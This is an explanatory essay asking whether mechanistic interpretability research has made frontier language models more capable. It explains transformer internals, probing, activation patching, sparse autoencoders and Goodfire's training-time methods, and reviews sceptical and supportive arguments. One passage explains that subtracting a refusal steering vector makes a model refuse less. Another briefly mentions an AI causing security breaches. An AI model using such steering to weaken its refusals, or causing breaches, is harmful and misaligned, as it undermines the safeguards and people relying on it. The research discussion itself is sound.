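# Has mechanistic interpretability made the best language models more capable?

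## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that cause it. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose how such a model learns, but the training process sets the model's billions of numbers, and nobody plans what each one does. Researchers in the field try to work out what these numbers do in the trained model. Many of them came from AI safety, hoping that understanding a model would make it easier to check and control.

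The claim is that no finding from mechanistic interpretability has made a state-of-the-art language model more capable. A state-of-the-art model is one of the most capable available at a given date, whether its developer publishes it or keeps it private. Researchers in the field disagree about whether the claim is true, and much of the disagreement comes from what they mean by "capable", "made" and "mechanistic interpretability".

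If interpretability does speed up AI, publishing it has a downside, at least for researchers who entered the field to make AI safer. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, weighed this downside and recommended that researchers first show work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people, and publish work with low potential widely. A 2024 post, *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, compared the field to the American space race, which took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The worry is that partly understanding a model likewise lets the large AI companies find out what is limiting it.

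If interpretability never improves anything, that also raises doubt about how deeply researchers understand the networks they study. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argued that understanding a network helps people align it about as much as it helps them make it more capable, and that the field had done little for capability because it was not yet good. The commenter's standard for "good" was a tool that would let someone read off how AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, chooses its moves, and then rewrite the algorithm by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve other practical goals, including better network design.

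On that definition, a long period in which interpretability didn't improve models would be weak evidence that the understanding it provides is shallow, because successful prediction would also count as understanding. The evidence is weaker still if few people have tried to use interpretability to improve models. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in the 2023 post that he judges work by what it teaches him about models and would be sad to see a field in which people gained status by making models better.

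### How a transformer processes text

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. The dominant design is the transformer. It begins by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the input. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Researchers call the running vector for each token the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the step at layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling, as

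$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream from the layer below. $\text{Attn}_\ell$ is the output of the attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. $\text{MLP}_\ell$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms each token's vector separately and often retrieves stored facts. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and every layer's output, and researchers can split that sum to see what each component contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

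An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token, then converts the scores into shares that sum to one. It averages the values according to those shares, multiplies the average by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The shares must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant, and they often concentrate on the first token, which researchers then call an attention sink.

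The numbers in the learned matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and after that they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular prompt, so a question about Paris and a question about tax law produce different activations from the same weights. An engineer can therefore alter a model's behaviour by changing either the weights or the activations. LoRA, a common method that needs few computing resources, learns a small addition to the weights. ReFT, a newer alternative, leaves the weights unchanged and learns edits to the activations.

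Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They may then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of data or tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, a person or program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely.

### The main tools

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations. A researcher collects activations from sentences with and without some property, such as being in the past tense, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Without proper experimental design, many early probing methods appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024, *Mechanistic?*). Researchers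 have since added controls for the probe's complexity, and they increasingly follow up with a causal test of whether the model uses the information.

Activation patching is the standard causal test. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these methods to non-experts, illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt, which yields "Paris", and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the second prompt, which yields "Rome", and runs it again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one token position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the activation there was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If nothing changes, the relevant information is elsewhere. A real study repeats this across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts, and measures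 the change in, for example, the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing and interchange intervention as other names for the technique.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out some behaviour. The best-known example joins two attention heads. One of them, an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Researchers can search for circuits by patching one connection at a time and discarding those that make little difference, which takes a separate run of the model for each connection. A faster but less accurate method estimates the importance of all the connections at once from two forward runs and one backward pass. A good circuit should be necessary, meaning that disabling it damages the behaviour,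 and sufficient, meaning that the behaviour survives when the researcher scrambles everything else. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits rarely meet both tests while staying small, and typically account for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

Single neurons are poor units for this work, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, a feature being a direction or pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. For the token "dog", to take an example from Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the features might include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Sparse autoencoders try to pull such features apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation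 $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In its basic form, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, $z$ holds the strengths of the dictionary entries, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using them. The first term rewards accuracy and the second pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers then label each entry by reading the texts that activate it most. The method needs no list of concepts in advance, which is its attraction, though many of the features it extracts may play no causal part in the model's output.

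A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its output in a chosen way. A simple way to compute one is to take the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text. For example, a researcher can subtract the average for requests the model answers from the average for requests it refuses. Adding the resulting vector makes refusal more likely, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. This is some causal evidence about how the model represents refusal, but Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that controls refusal may not be the only way the model represents it, and may not capture the whole representation.

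### What counts as a gain, and as producing one

A capability gain is better performance on tasks with the same money and computing power, or equal performance with less of either. People use the phrase for at least three outcomes: the best models can do something no model could do before, a developer reaches an existing level of ability with less money or computing power, or a model behaves better on one task.

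More efficient algorithms can raise the ceiling on performance or lower the cost of reaching a given level. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write performance as $p = f(b)$, where $b$ is the computing budget for training and $f$ stands for the efficiency of the algorithms. When $f$ improves, a developer can keep $p$ fixed and spend less, which they call the access effect, or keep $b$ fixed and get higher performance, which they call the performance effect. Their example of the access effect is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because chips improved. Such classifiers left the frontier long ago, but the same reasoning applies to language models.

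Savings in training can therefore make the best models more capable, but only if a frontier developer adopts the technique and uses the savings to train a stronger model, and only if the technique still works at that scale. A method that halves the cost of training a small model may fail either condition. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a measured quantity such as the error in predicting text, from capability, meaning the real-world problems a model can solve. Performance improves smoothly, but capabilities may appear abruptly, so we cannot infer from a small gain in performance how much more a model can do.

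Better behaviour on one task is the weakest of the three. If a steering vector raises a model's score on a quiz about common misconceptions, the model may have become more capable, or it may have become more cautious and lost points elsewhere. The result counts as a capability gain only if the model's other abilities do not get worse and the same improvement could not have been achieved with less effort, for example by rewording the prompt.

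"Produced" also has stricter and looser senses. In the most direct sense, engineers use an interpretability tool while building a model, and the tool improves the model. The 2023 post on publishing describes such a case, in which a team can reliably detect whether a network has learned a concept and so gets through rounds of fine-tuning faster. In a looser sense, someone explains how a mechanism works, and someone else uses that explanation to design an architecture or a training method. According to the post, two teams said they had done this with induction heads. In such cases, the design may fail even if the finding is correct, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the finding.

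The loosest kind of contribution is general influence on how researchers think, which is also the hardest to test. In the discussion under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one participant pointed out that machine learning courses make heavy use of the work of Chris Olah, a founder of the field, and took this as a sign that his work helps people become better engineers. Another offered to bet at even odds that a survey of good engineers would put nothing by Olah among their ten most recommended readings. The first participant would take the bet only at two to one. Such a survey would show which readings engineers admire, but not whether those readings improved their models.

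In all three senses, the credit that matters is for the counterfactual contribution, the part of an advance that would not have happened, or would have come later, without the interpretability work. A citation in a paper's introduction shows that its authors had read the earlier result, but not whether they would have built the same thing without it.

An invented case shows how much the answer depends on these choices. A researcher patches activations in a small open model and finds four attention heads that pair each closing bracket with its opening one. An engineer at a large AI company reads the paper and replaces some of the attention heads in the company's next model with a component built to pair brackets using less compute. The new model matches the old one on coding tests with 5% less training compute.

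In this example, interpretability has produced a capability gain if a saving counts as a gain and informing a design counts as producing it. It has not if a gain requires a higher ceiling, since the new model can do nothing the old one could not, although the answer would change if the company used the spare 5% for further training. It also has not if only direct use of a tool counts, because nobody at the company looked inside a model. If a colleague would have found the same component by trial and error a month later, the counterfactual contribution is one month's use of a 5% saving.

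### Where the field ends

Researchers also dispute which work counts as mechanistic interpretability. Olah coined the name, which first appeared in public in 2020, to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, which mark the pixels or words that most affect an output but don't explain the steps in between. The distinction was clear among researchers who worked on images. It blurred when the work moved to language models in 2021, because language researchers had been probing activations and analysing neurons since about 2016, and had later begun studying attention maps, without using the name.

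Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. The narrow technical meaning covers only research that uncovers causal mechanisms inside the network, while the broad technical meaning covers any description of a model's internals. The other two meanings are cultural. One covers any work from the community that grew up around Olah's research, and the other covers all interpretability research on AI. A community label is a poor guide for judging the claim, because whether a finding counted would depend on who made it.

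*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses an even stricter definition. It limits the field to falsifiable causal explanations that follow a process from end to end, and excludes work that looks for human concepts in a network. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that an end-to-end requirement excludes most of the field's early work, including the work on induction heads, which are only one component on the path from input to output.

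Nearly everyone else counts a reverse-engineered circuit, confirmed by patching, as mechanistic interpretability. They disagree about simpler methods. Rai and colleagues use the broad technical definition, which includes probes and measurements of attention patterns, but concede that the boundary is arguable. Sharkey and colleagues include probes but note that they detect correlations. Barez and colleagues require both engagement with a model's internals and a causal claim based on intervention, so they count a probe as mechanistic only when someone uses the direction it found to change the model's behavior.

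Potts (2025) defines interpretability most broadly, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a reply to the field's critics. He counts the long, informal study of attention by engineers in general as interpretability work, though he grants that it may be ad hoc and rely on intuition. He thinks sceptics define the field too narrowly if they exclude the step from analysis to improvement.

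The broadest and narrowest definitions of interpretability both come close to settling the question before any evidence is considered. If all careful study of a network's internals is interpretability, then almost every improvement made by people who understood what they were fixing counts, and the claim is unlikely to be true. If only complete end-to-end explanations qualify, almost nothing counts, and the claim is almost certain to be true whatever happens. The causal test that Barez and colleagues use leaves the question open to evidence, and it can be applied to one piece of work at a time. If the researcher in the bracket case had only plotted where the four heads direct their attention, the finding would have met the broad definition but not the causal one, until somebody patched the heads and saw the model get the brackets wrong.

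## The case that no gain has reached the best models

Sceptics developed their case in 2023, in LessWrong comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. The post was about H3, a December 2022 architecture that replaces attention with a state space model, which carries a fixed-size state from token to token. H3's designers had drawn on research into induction heads by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The post's author considered this a real example of interpretability contributing to capability research, but thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art.

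Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who had co-written *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, replied that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction. Earlier papers had also credited interpretability with advances in capability. As far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to a state-of-the-art model, and none had persisted with scaling, that is, kept helping when developers trained a larger model on more data. Many changes help a small model but not a large one, because the large model learns the same thing without them.

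### The Bitter Lesson

Chan expected such failures because of the Bitter Lesson, an idea named after Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Most progress in these areas had come from general-purpose methods that improved as computing power became cheaper, though researchers liked to believe it would come from clever ways of representing what they knew about the problem. Sutton thought they had been slow to accept the lesson, partly because it is satisfying to get results from one's own understanding.

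The worry for interpretability is that researchers will discover how a model does something and then build that method into the next model by hand. If they find the attention heads that copy names from earlier in a text and design a component to do the copying, a small model benefits because it no longer has to learn this. A large model would have learned to copy anyway, perhaps in a better way, and the fixed component may only hinder it.

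Chan wrote that the lesson applied to almost all attempts to build additional structure into neural networks. Another participant said that attention was an obvious exception and asked for others. Chan named residual connections, improved positional encodings and layer normalisation. Residual connections create the residual stream, positional encodings tell the model where each token is in the text, and layer normalisation rescales the vectors to keep their numbers in a workable range. These components make a deep network easier to train, or help information move through it, without building in any knowledge of grammar or facts. A larger network needs that help at least as much as a small one.

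These exceptions weaken the Bitter Lesson as an objection to interpretability. Potts denies that a design informed by interpretability has to build in human knowledge. His example, also on Chan's list, is research on how transformers represent word order. Researchers studied transformers that used absolute positional encodings, identified the encodings' limitations, and developed schemes that helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts argues that scaling up the old encodings would not have been enough. But he calls this research interpretability in a broad sense, and it might not meet a causal definition.

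The lesson is also weaker in some fields than in others. Michael Nielsen quotes the researchers Kyle Cranmer and Danilo Rezende on physics problems where networks are close to hopeless until their designers build in the symmetries of the physical system. Rezende thinks the lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak. Nobody has laws of language as exact as those symmetries, so this exception is little help to someone who wants to build a finding into a language model.

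Interpretability may have a better chance of improving models through their training data. The ICLR blog post *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* points out that Sutton's Bitter Lesson leaves room for handcrafted resources used in training, and that language models depend on people for high-quality text. Sutton has called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the lesson at all. If interpretability helped developers choose better data, the lesson would give little reason to expect the gain to disappear with scale.

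### Two broader denials

Another commenter on LessWrong claimed more broadly in 2023 that research on transparency had produced "pretty much zero capabilities externalities", meaning almost no side effects on capability. The commenter asked for one substantial state-of-the-art advance that such research had decisively influenced, and added that being able to imagine an influence was not evidence of one. Someone suggested Hyena, an architecture that builds on H3, as an example if it performed as well as reported.

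The commenter also proposed measuring side effects by recording a model's general accuracy alongside a safety score, such as how well a method detects hidden triggers in the model, and checking whether a safety technique raises both. This would catch a technique that improves a model directly, but it would miss cases like H3, where someone reads about a mechanism and designs a new architecture a year later.

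In 2024, commenters on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* discussed whether interpretability was popular because it helped AI companies build better models. One doubted this, and didn't think anyone had yet used interpretability to make "any major counterfactual contribution to capabilities". This claim is easier to defend than Chan's. If interpretability had produced a small saving in a leading model, or a large one that other engineers were about to find without it, Chan would be wrong but the commenter could still be right.

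The commenter also warned against using the paper that introduces a technique as the main evidence that it is good, and dismissed news articles about such papers as noise. The warning is reasonable, because researchers who introduce a technique choose what to compare it with, usually know best how to tune it, and publish before other teams have tried it on larger models. By this standard, the H3 and Hyena papers show little more than that their designers had read the work on induction heads and got promising results.

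The same commenter thought that mechanistic understanding had historically underperformed as a research strategy. They expected interpretability to start helping with capability as it improved, but were uncertain whether it would ever help more than working on capability directly. That comparison matters to a company deciding where to put its researchers, because even if interpretability produced a real gain, the same people might have found a larger one by running ordinary experiments.

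### Whether anyone can explain a large model

The sceptics on LessWrong argued mostly from past results. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the results are unlikely to improve. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but people need an explanation short enough to work with, ideally one that fits in short-term memory, which might mean a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. A terabyte is a billion kilobytes, so an explanation that short would have to leave out almost everything.

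Hendrycks and Hiscott then reason that if a short and complete explanation of a language model did exist, the model could probably be far simpler and orders of magnitude more efficient, and there would have been no need for such a complex system. By this reasoning, finding the explanation would be an enormous capability gain, because engineers could run it in place of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who similarly said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

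A shorter explanation can still describe a model's main patterns, but Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that it loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. In one of their examples, from 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT and found a convincing pattern, which vanished when they used a different dataset. In another, from 2023, a DeepMind team spent months on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found a group of components, or circuit, that seemed to carry out one task. Those components did worse when the team slightly changed the task's format. Researchers can now search for circuits faster, but the models have also grown. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla would take up about 140 gigabytes, a fraction of the size that Hendrycks and Hiscott give for advanced models.

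This argument is strong against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but much weaker against using a partial explanation to improve the model. An engineer who wants to save computing power may need to understand only one wasteful component. A component that looks useless on a researcher's test prompts may still handle rare inputs, and removing it could do damage that average scores barely show. But the engineer can test for that by training the altered model and measuring it on a wide range of tasks, without explaining the rest of the network.

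Both sides appeal to biology. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it would be intractable to understand living things by starting from subatomic particles. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than organisms, and that the difficulty of organisms has not deterred biologists. Biologists have explained many single mechanisms, and used some of them in medicine, without a complete account of any animal. The sceptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online debate, found current work far from useful and thought it left much of models' performance unexplained, but accepted that a new field might similarly become useful by slowly getting more powerful.

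Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". They judge the field mainly as a way to understand AI and make it safer, so their conclusion is about more than capability. It doesn't cover representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and amplifies or suppresses them. They recommend that approach and credit it with making models more honest and harder to attack. Many people would count it as mechanistic interpretability, though, because it intervenes on activations.

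### How much an observer could know

Most of the case rests on people not knowing of a gain, which is weaker than knowing there has been none. A participant in the 2024 discussion asked how sure the commenter was that they would know if a technique that multiplied the value of training compute owed a lot to interpretability. The participant also mentioned Hyena and Anthropic's work on steering vectors. The commenter replied that steering with sparse autoencoders did not obviously beat other kinds of steering, and that papers on cheaper substitutes for attention were probably bad unless proven otherwise. The commenter didn't say how likely they would be to hear of a hidden gain.

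That likelihood makes a large difference. Let $p$ be the probability that a gain exists, before anyone asks the observer, and let $v$ be the probability that the observer would know about it if it did. If the observer knows of no gain, the probability that one exists becomes

$$\frac{p(1-v)}{p(1-v)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 50%. Hearing of no gain lowers the probability to about 9% for an observer who would know of 90% of such gains, but only to about 44% for one who would know of 20%.

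Outsiders can detect only some types of gain. When a company publishes a model's weights and code, anyone can check whether the model contains a component from a particular paper. But the weights don't show why the engineers chose that component, or whether someone used a probe to find a fault in the training data. If the model is closed, outsiders often can't check even the architecture. Because of commercial secrecy, an employee may know a lot about one laboratory but little about the others. The 2024 commenter said they could not discuss many details, which suggests some inside knowledge. Their impression was that the most important intuitions behind capability research came from outside interpretability.

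A lack of reports is stronger evidence against many gains than against one. If an observer had an independent 20% chance of hearing about each of ten gains, the chance of hearing about none would be 11%. The chances would not be independent, though, if one company had made all ten gains and kept them secret.

Chan pointed out another limit in his original comment. So few advances in capability last that each failure provides little information, while a single success could have a very large effect. Suppose one architecture paper in fifty leads to a change in a leading model, and interpretability has inspired ten architecture papers. Even if interpretability were as good a source of ideas as any other, there would be about an 82% chance that none of the ten led to such a change. A fairer test would compare how often ideas from interpretability last with how often other ideas do.

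### Chan's concession and later views

In March 2024 Chan wrote about the paper on Mamba, a newer state space model whose designers also cited interpretability as an inspiration. He read it as showing that Mamba matched modern transformers for the same amount of training compute and was much more efficient at generating text. He called this line of work the strongest argument that mechanistic interpretability had concrete effects on capability. He and Neel Nanda had previously argued that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models, and he now found that argument "substantially weaker". He said he didn't know whether Mamba was a big deal. Developers have since built models that combine similar layers with ordinary attention.

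Chan doubted that mechanistic interpretability deserved much of the credit for Mamba, or had much "Shapley" in it, as he put it. The Shapley value divides credit by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. If either the research on induction heads or the older practice of testing models on toy tasks would have been enough to inspire Mamba, each would get half the Shapley credit, even though removing either one alone would have changed nothing. Chan noted that studying toy tasks was not a new idea, and that Mamba's designers hadn't used the measurements from Anthropic's paper. Someone who replied to him could imagine state space models reaching the same point without any interpretability research.

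Chan worked on mechanistic interpretability for part of this period, before rejoining METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in August 2024. In a comment collected in *All of LawrenceC's Comments + Replies*, he later listed the past decade's breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. His list includes residual connections, transformers, training on human feedback, the discovery that larger models keep improving, and prompting models to reason in steps. Nothing on it comes from mechanistic interpretability, though a real gain could be too small for such a list.

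Hendrycks and Hiscott took a firmer position in May 2025, arguing that research on mechanistic interpretability should continue with fewer resources and that plans should assume it will not succeed. They open their essay by reporting that Google DeepMind, where Nanda works, had given mechanistic interpretability lower priority that March, but they later say the cut was to work on sparse autoencoders, a single tool. Another critic, reviewing predictions from an earlier essay criticizing the field, still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a practical goal on a realistic model, but was no longer confident that this would remain true.

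## The case that interpretability has helped, or soon will

Many people who expect interpretability to make models more capable worry about this, because they want safety research to get ahead of capability. Others think interpretability has already helped by teaching engineers how neural networks work. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products, argues that developers will train better models once they can see what a model is learning.

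### The same insight serves safety and capability

Some people worry that interpretability will make models more capable, because people find it easier to improve a system they understand. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* compared this to biology, where better understanding led to better medicine. The 2023 post acknowledged that most advances in capability had come from high-level insights and trial and error, and very few from research on the insides of particular networks. But it predicted that this could change once interpretability caught up with the best models, because better tools would help capability roughly in proportion to how much they helped safety.

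One contributor to the post, Lucius, explained why the gains could be very large. Lucius thought that to align a model properly and detect deception, researchers would probably need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that was about as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Engineers had found the architectures of the time mostly by guesswork, so there was little reason to think these were close to the best that existing chips and data allowed. Anyone who understood models well enough to write one by hand might see how to build a much better one. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a short explanation of a language model exists, but they agree that one would probably make models far more efficient.

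A commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post about H3 argued that anyone who publishes a finding should expect others to use it mostly for capability, because more people work on capability than on safety, and safety is the harder problem. If 100 capability researchers and 5 safety researchers read a paper, and each has a 1% chance of finding a use for it, the chance that at least one capability researcher finds a use is 63%, against 5% for the safety researchers.

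Another participant replied that this doesn't clearly follow. Capability may be easier to improve because there are many ways to do it, so one more may not help at all. A company with twenty promising ideas and enough chips to test five gains little from another ordinary idea, while safety researchers with no workable approach to a problem could gain a great deal from their first. If this is right, engineers could use ideas from interpretability for years without making the best models much better than they would have been anyway.

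The commenter who made the argument from numbers also thought that more and better papers had used interpretability for capability than for safety. But this is a comparison of attempts, and Chan argued that none of the attempts he knew of had lasted.

Stephen Casper, another contributor to the post on publishing, doubted that interpretability and capability usually go together, because many techniques that make a network easier to interpret, such as dividing it into modules, tend to make it worse at its task. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, similarly reports that models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that interpretable designs will soon produce a state-of-the-art model, but it doesn't apply to research on ordinary models,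 since studying a model doesn't make it perform worse.

Some of those who fear that interpretability will make models more capable want researchers to publish less. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, wanted a large community of interpretability researchers who would share their findings only with each other and promise not to use them for capability. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* also argues that there are reasons to keep even interpretability research closed, though it accepts that other reasons might outweigh them. If researchers followed this advice, outsiders would be least likely to hear about the most useful findings, so not having heard of a gain would be weaker evidence that none exists.

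### Olah's influence on engineers

In the 2024 discussion of the rocket analogy, one participant responded to the claim that interpretability had made no major contribution. The participant argued that Chris Olah's work had shaped how a huge number of people think about deep learning and had probably led to many better decisions about capability. The participant compared the work to *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a textbook popular with many of the best machine learning researchers. It is hard to name an advance that came from the book, the participant argued, but good explanations of the basics make people better at their work.

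The commenter who had made the denial replied that such diffuse influence is very hard to attribute. They also doubted that interpretability had given capability researchers much of their intuition, and asked for an example of interpretability work that had made a difference.

In an earlier discussion, one participant looked through Olah's blog and found mostly research on vision models, which in their view had not made vision models better. The blog also had work on recurrent networks, which transformers had since replaced in language modelling, and an explanation of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each weight during training. A publicly available Stanford course explained backpropagation in much the same way. Another participant replied that the basic ideas carry over to other architectures. Olah's research on vision described how networks build complicated features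 out of simple ones, such as edges, and people now talk about language models in similar terms.

The shared vocabulary is good evidence that Olah influenced how researchers talk, but weaker evidence that he changed what engineers built. The textbook comparison also makes his contribution look smaller. Without *Linear Algebra Done Right*, students would have learned from another book, so its contribution is only the difference between the two. The same is true of his explanation of backpropagation. His research on features is a better example for this argument because few other people were doing it, so it would have been harder to replace.

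Interpretability research may also make models more capable by training engineers. A participant in the 2024 discussion was confident that many young safety researchers choose the field partly because it teaches ordinary machine learning engineering, which leads to well-paid jobs. Another found this plausible but doubted that companies such as Google DeepMind support interpretability in order to recruit capability researchers. Even if they do, the gain comes from having more engineers, which any other engineering training would also produce, so it wouldn't show that a finding about the inside of a model had been useful.

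### Goodfire's argument for looking inside during training

Neel Nanda wrote in the 2023 post on publishing that using interpretability to assist training on human feedback could easily improve both capability and safety. Goodfire has since built a research programme around a similar idea, which Thomas McGrath describes in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026).

McGrath argues that training is usually more like a heater on a timer than one with a thermostat. The timer runs the heater for an hour however warm the room gets, which control theory calls an open-loop system. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature and adjusting the heater. In training, developers choose the data and the objective, train the model, test it, change something and train again, but they can't see what the model learns from each example in time to correct it.

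The comparison exaggerates a little. Developers track a model's error throughout training, and they can test saved copies and change the data for later stages. McGrath himself grants that scaling laws, which predict how error falls as models and datasets grow, have helped substantially. But developers can't tell from a single error number which concepts an example has strengthened.

He illustrates the alternative with a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths, and also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two effects, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features active in the text, and calculates how strongly the text pushes on each one:

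$$a_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t,j}\,(f_j \cdot g_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $z_{t,j}$ is how active that feature is at token $t$. The gradient $g_t$ shows how the training error would change if the residual stream at that token changed. In McGrath's example, the affected features include encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So", which have little to do with maths or pirates.

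A developer could then choose to keep the maths and discard the rest. The obvious method, deleting the pirate direction from the gradient, fails because the model learns the same habit another way. McGrath says other algorithms avoid this problem by not working against what training teaches. He concedes that a developer could solve this toy example in other ways, such as by generating maths solutions in plain English, but says his approach has the advantage of working on each example during training and needing no extra data.

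Interpretability could make models more capable by helping them learn more from each piece of feedback. An expert who reviews a model's answer may write a paragraph about what is wrong with it, but conventional training reduces this to a score or a preference between two answers. If interpretability could match the expert's words to parts of the network, training could correct those parts directly and might need far fewer examples. McGrath compares the change to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering. It would count as a capability gain only if it saved more resources than the extra analysis used, and he accepts that any technique used in training has to be worth the computing power it takes.

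McGrath responds to the Bitter Lesson by saying that Goodfire wants to use more computation to decide what a model should learn from each example, not to write human ideas into the network. This answers the objection to hand-built components, but a larger model trained on more varied data might still separate the maths from the pirate talk by itself.

The plan also depends on tools that don't yet exist. Sparse autoencoders describe features as straight directions, and McGrath says networks also represent things in curved structures that researchers can't yet describe well. A feature's meaning may drift during training, which would make its label wrong. Reinforcement learning adds long sequences of actions, so there is far more to interpret. McGrath says Goodfire's current techniques can shape relatively simple behaviours, and he expects most of the early benefit to come after pretraining.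 In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes open models, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes.

Researchers disagree about how soon better tools will arrive. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, also at Goodfire, published a blog post arguing that researchers had misread structures that only looked tangled. His evidence came from Inception v1, an early image-recognition model. One of its neurons responds to both cars and cats, so it seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but Cammarata found that it detects a V shape common to both. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Potts considered the post little more than a hunch, although he defends the field against its critics. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less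 than 0.01% of a top model's workings. If he is right, the hand-written model that Lucius imagined is a long way off. McGrath's plan requires less understanding, because a developer can shape a broad trait such as verbosity without understanding the whole model.

Goodfire has a large commercial interest in being right. On the day it published McGrath's essay, it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. OpenAI later considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026). OpenAI's interest is some evidence that a leading developer finds the technology valuable. But the talks took place while OpenAI was trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches, and it might have been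 willing to pay a lot for help with that even if the tools did nothing for capability.

McGrath presents the work as a way to speed up alignment, and says Goodfire is not trying to build a self-improving superintelligence. This would probably not reassure people who fear interpretability, because a method that lets a model learn more from each example would be just as useful to a developer who only wanted a more capable model.

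### What a survey of improvements contains

Zhang and colleagues argue that interpretability already yields improvements in alignment, capability and efficiency. They list more than 200 papers and describe a common procedure, in which researchers locate the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour and then alter them. Their capability category covers languages, factual knowledge and reasoning, but it also includes methods that are not capability gains, such as making a model forget facts or answer in a different language.

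The examples below come from the survey's discussion of capability and efficiency. The survey doesn't give the model's size in any of them.

| Change | Baseline | Size of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Train a single steering vector for reasoning | Model fully tuned with reinforcement learning | Equal reasoning performance; saving not given |
| Fine-tune only the components most important for reasoning | Not given | Better calculation; no figure |
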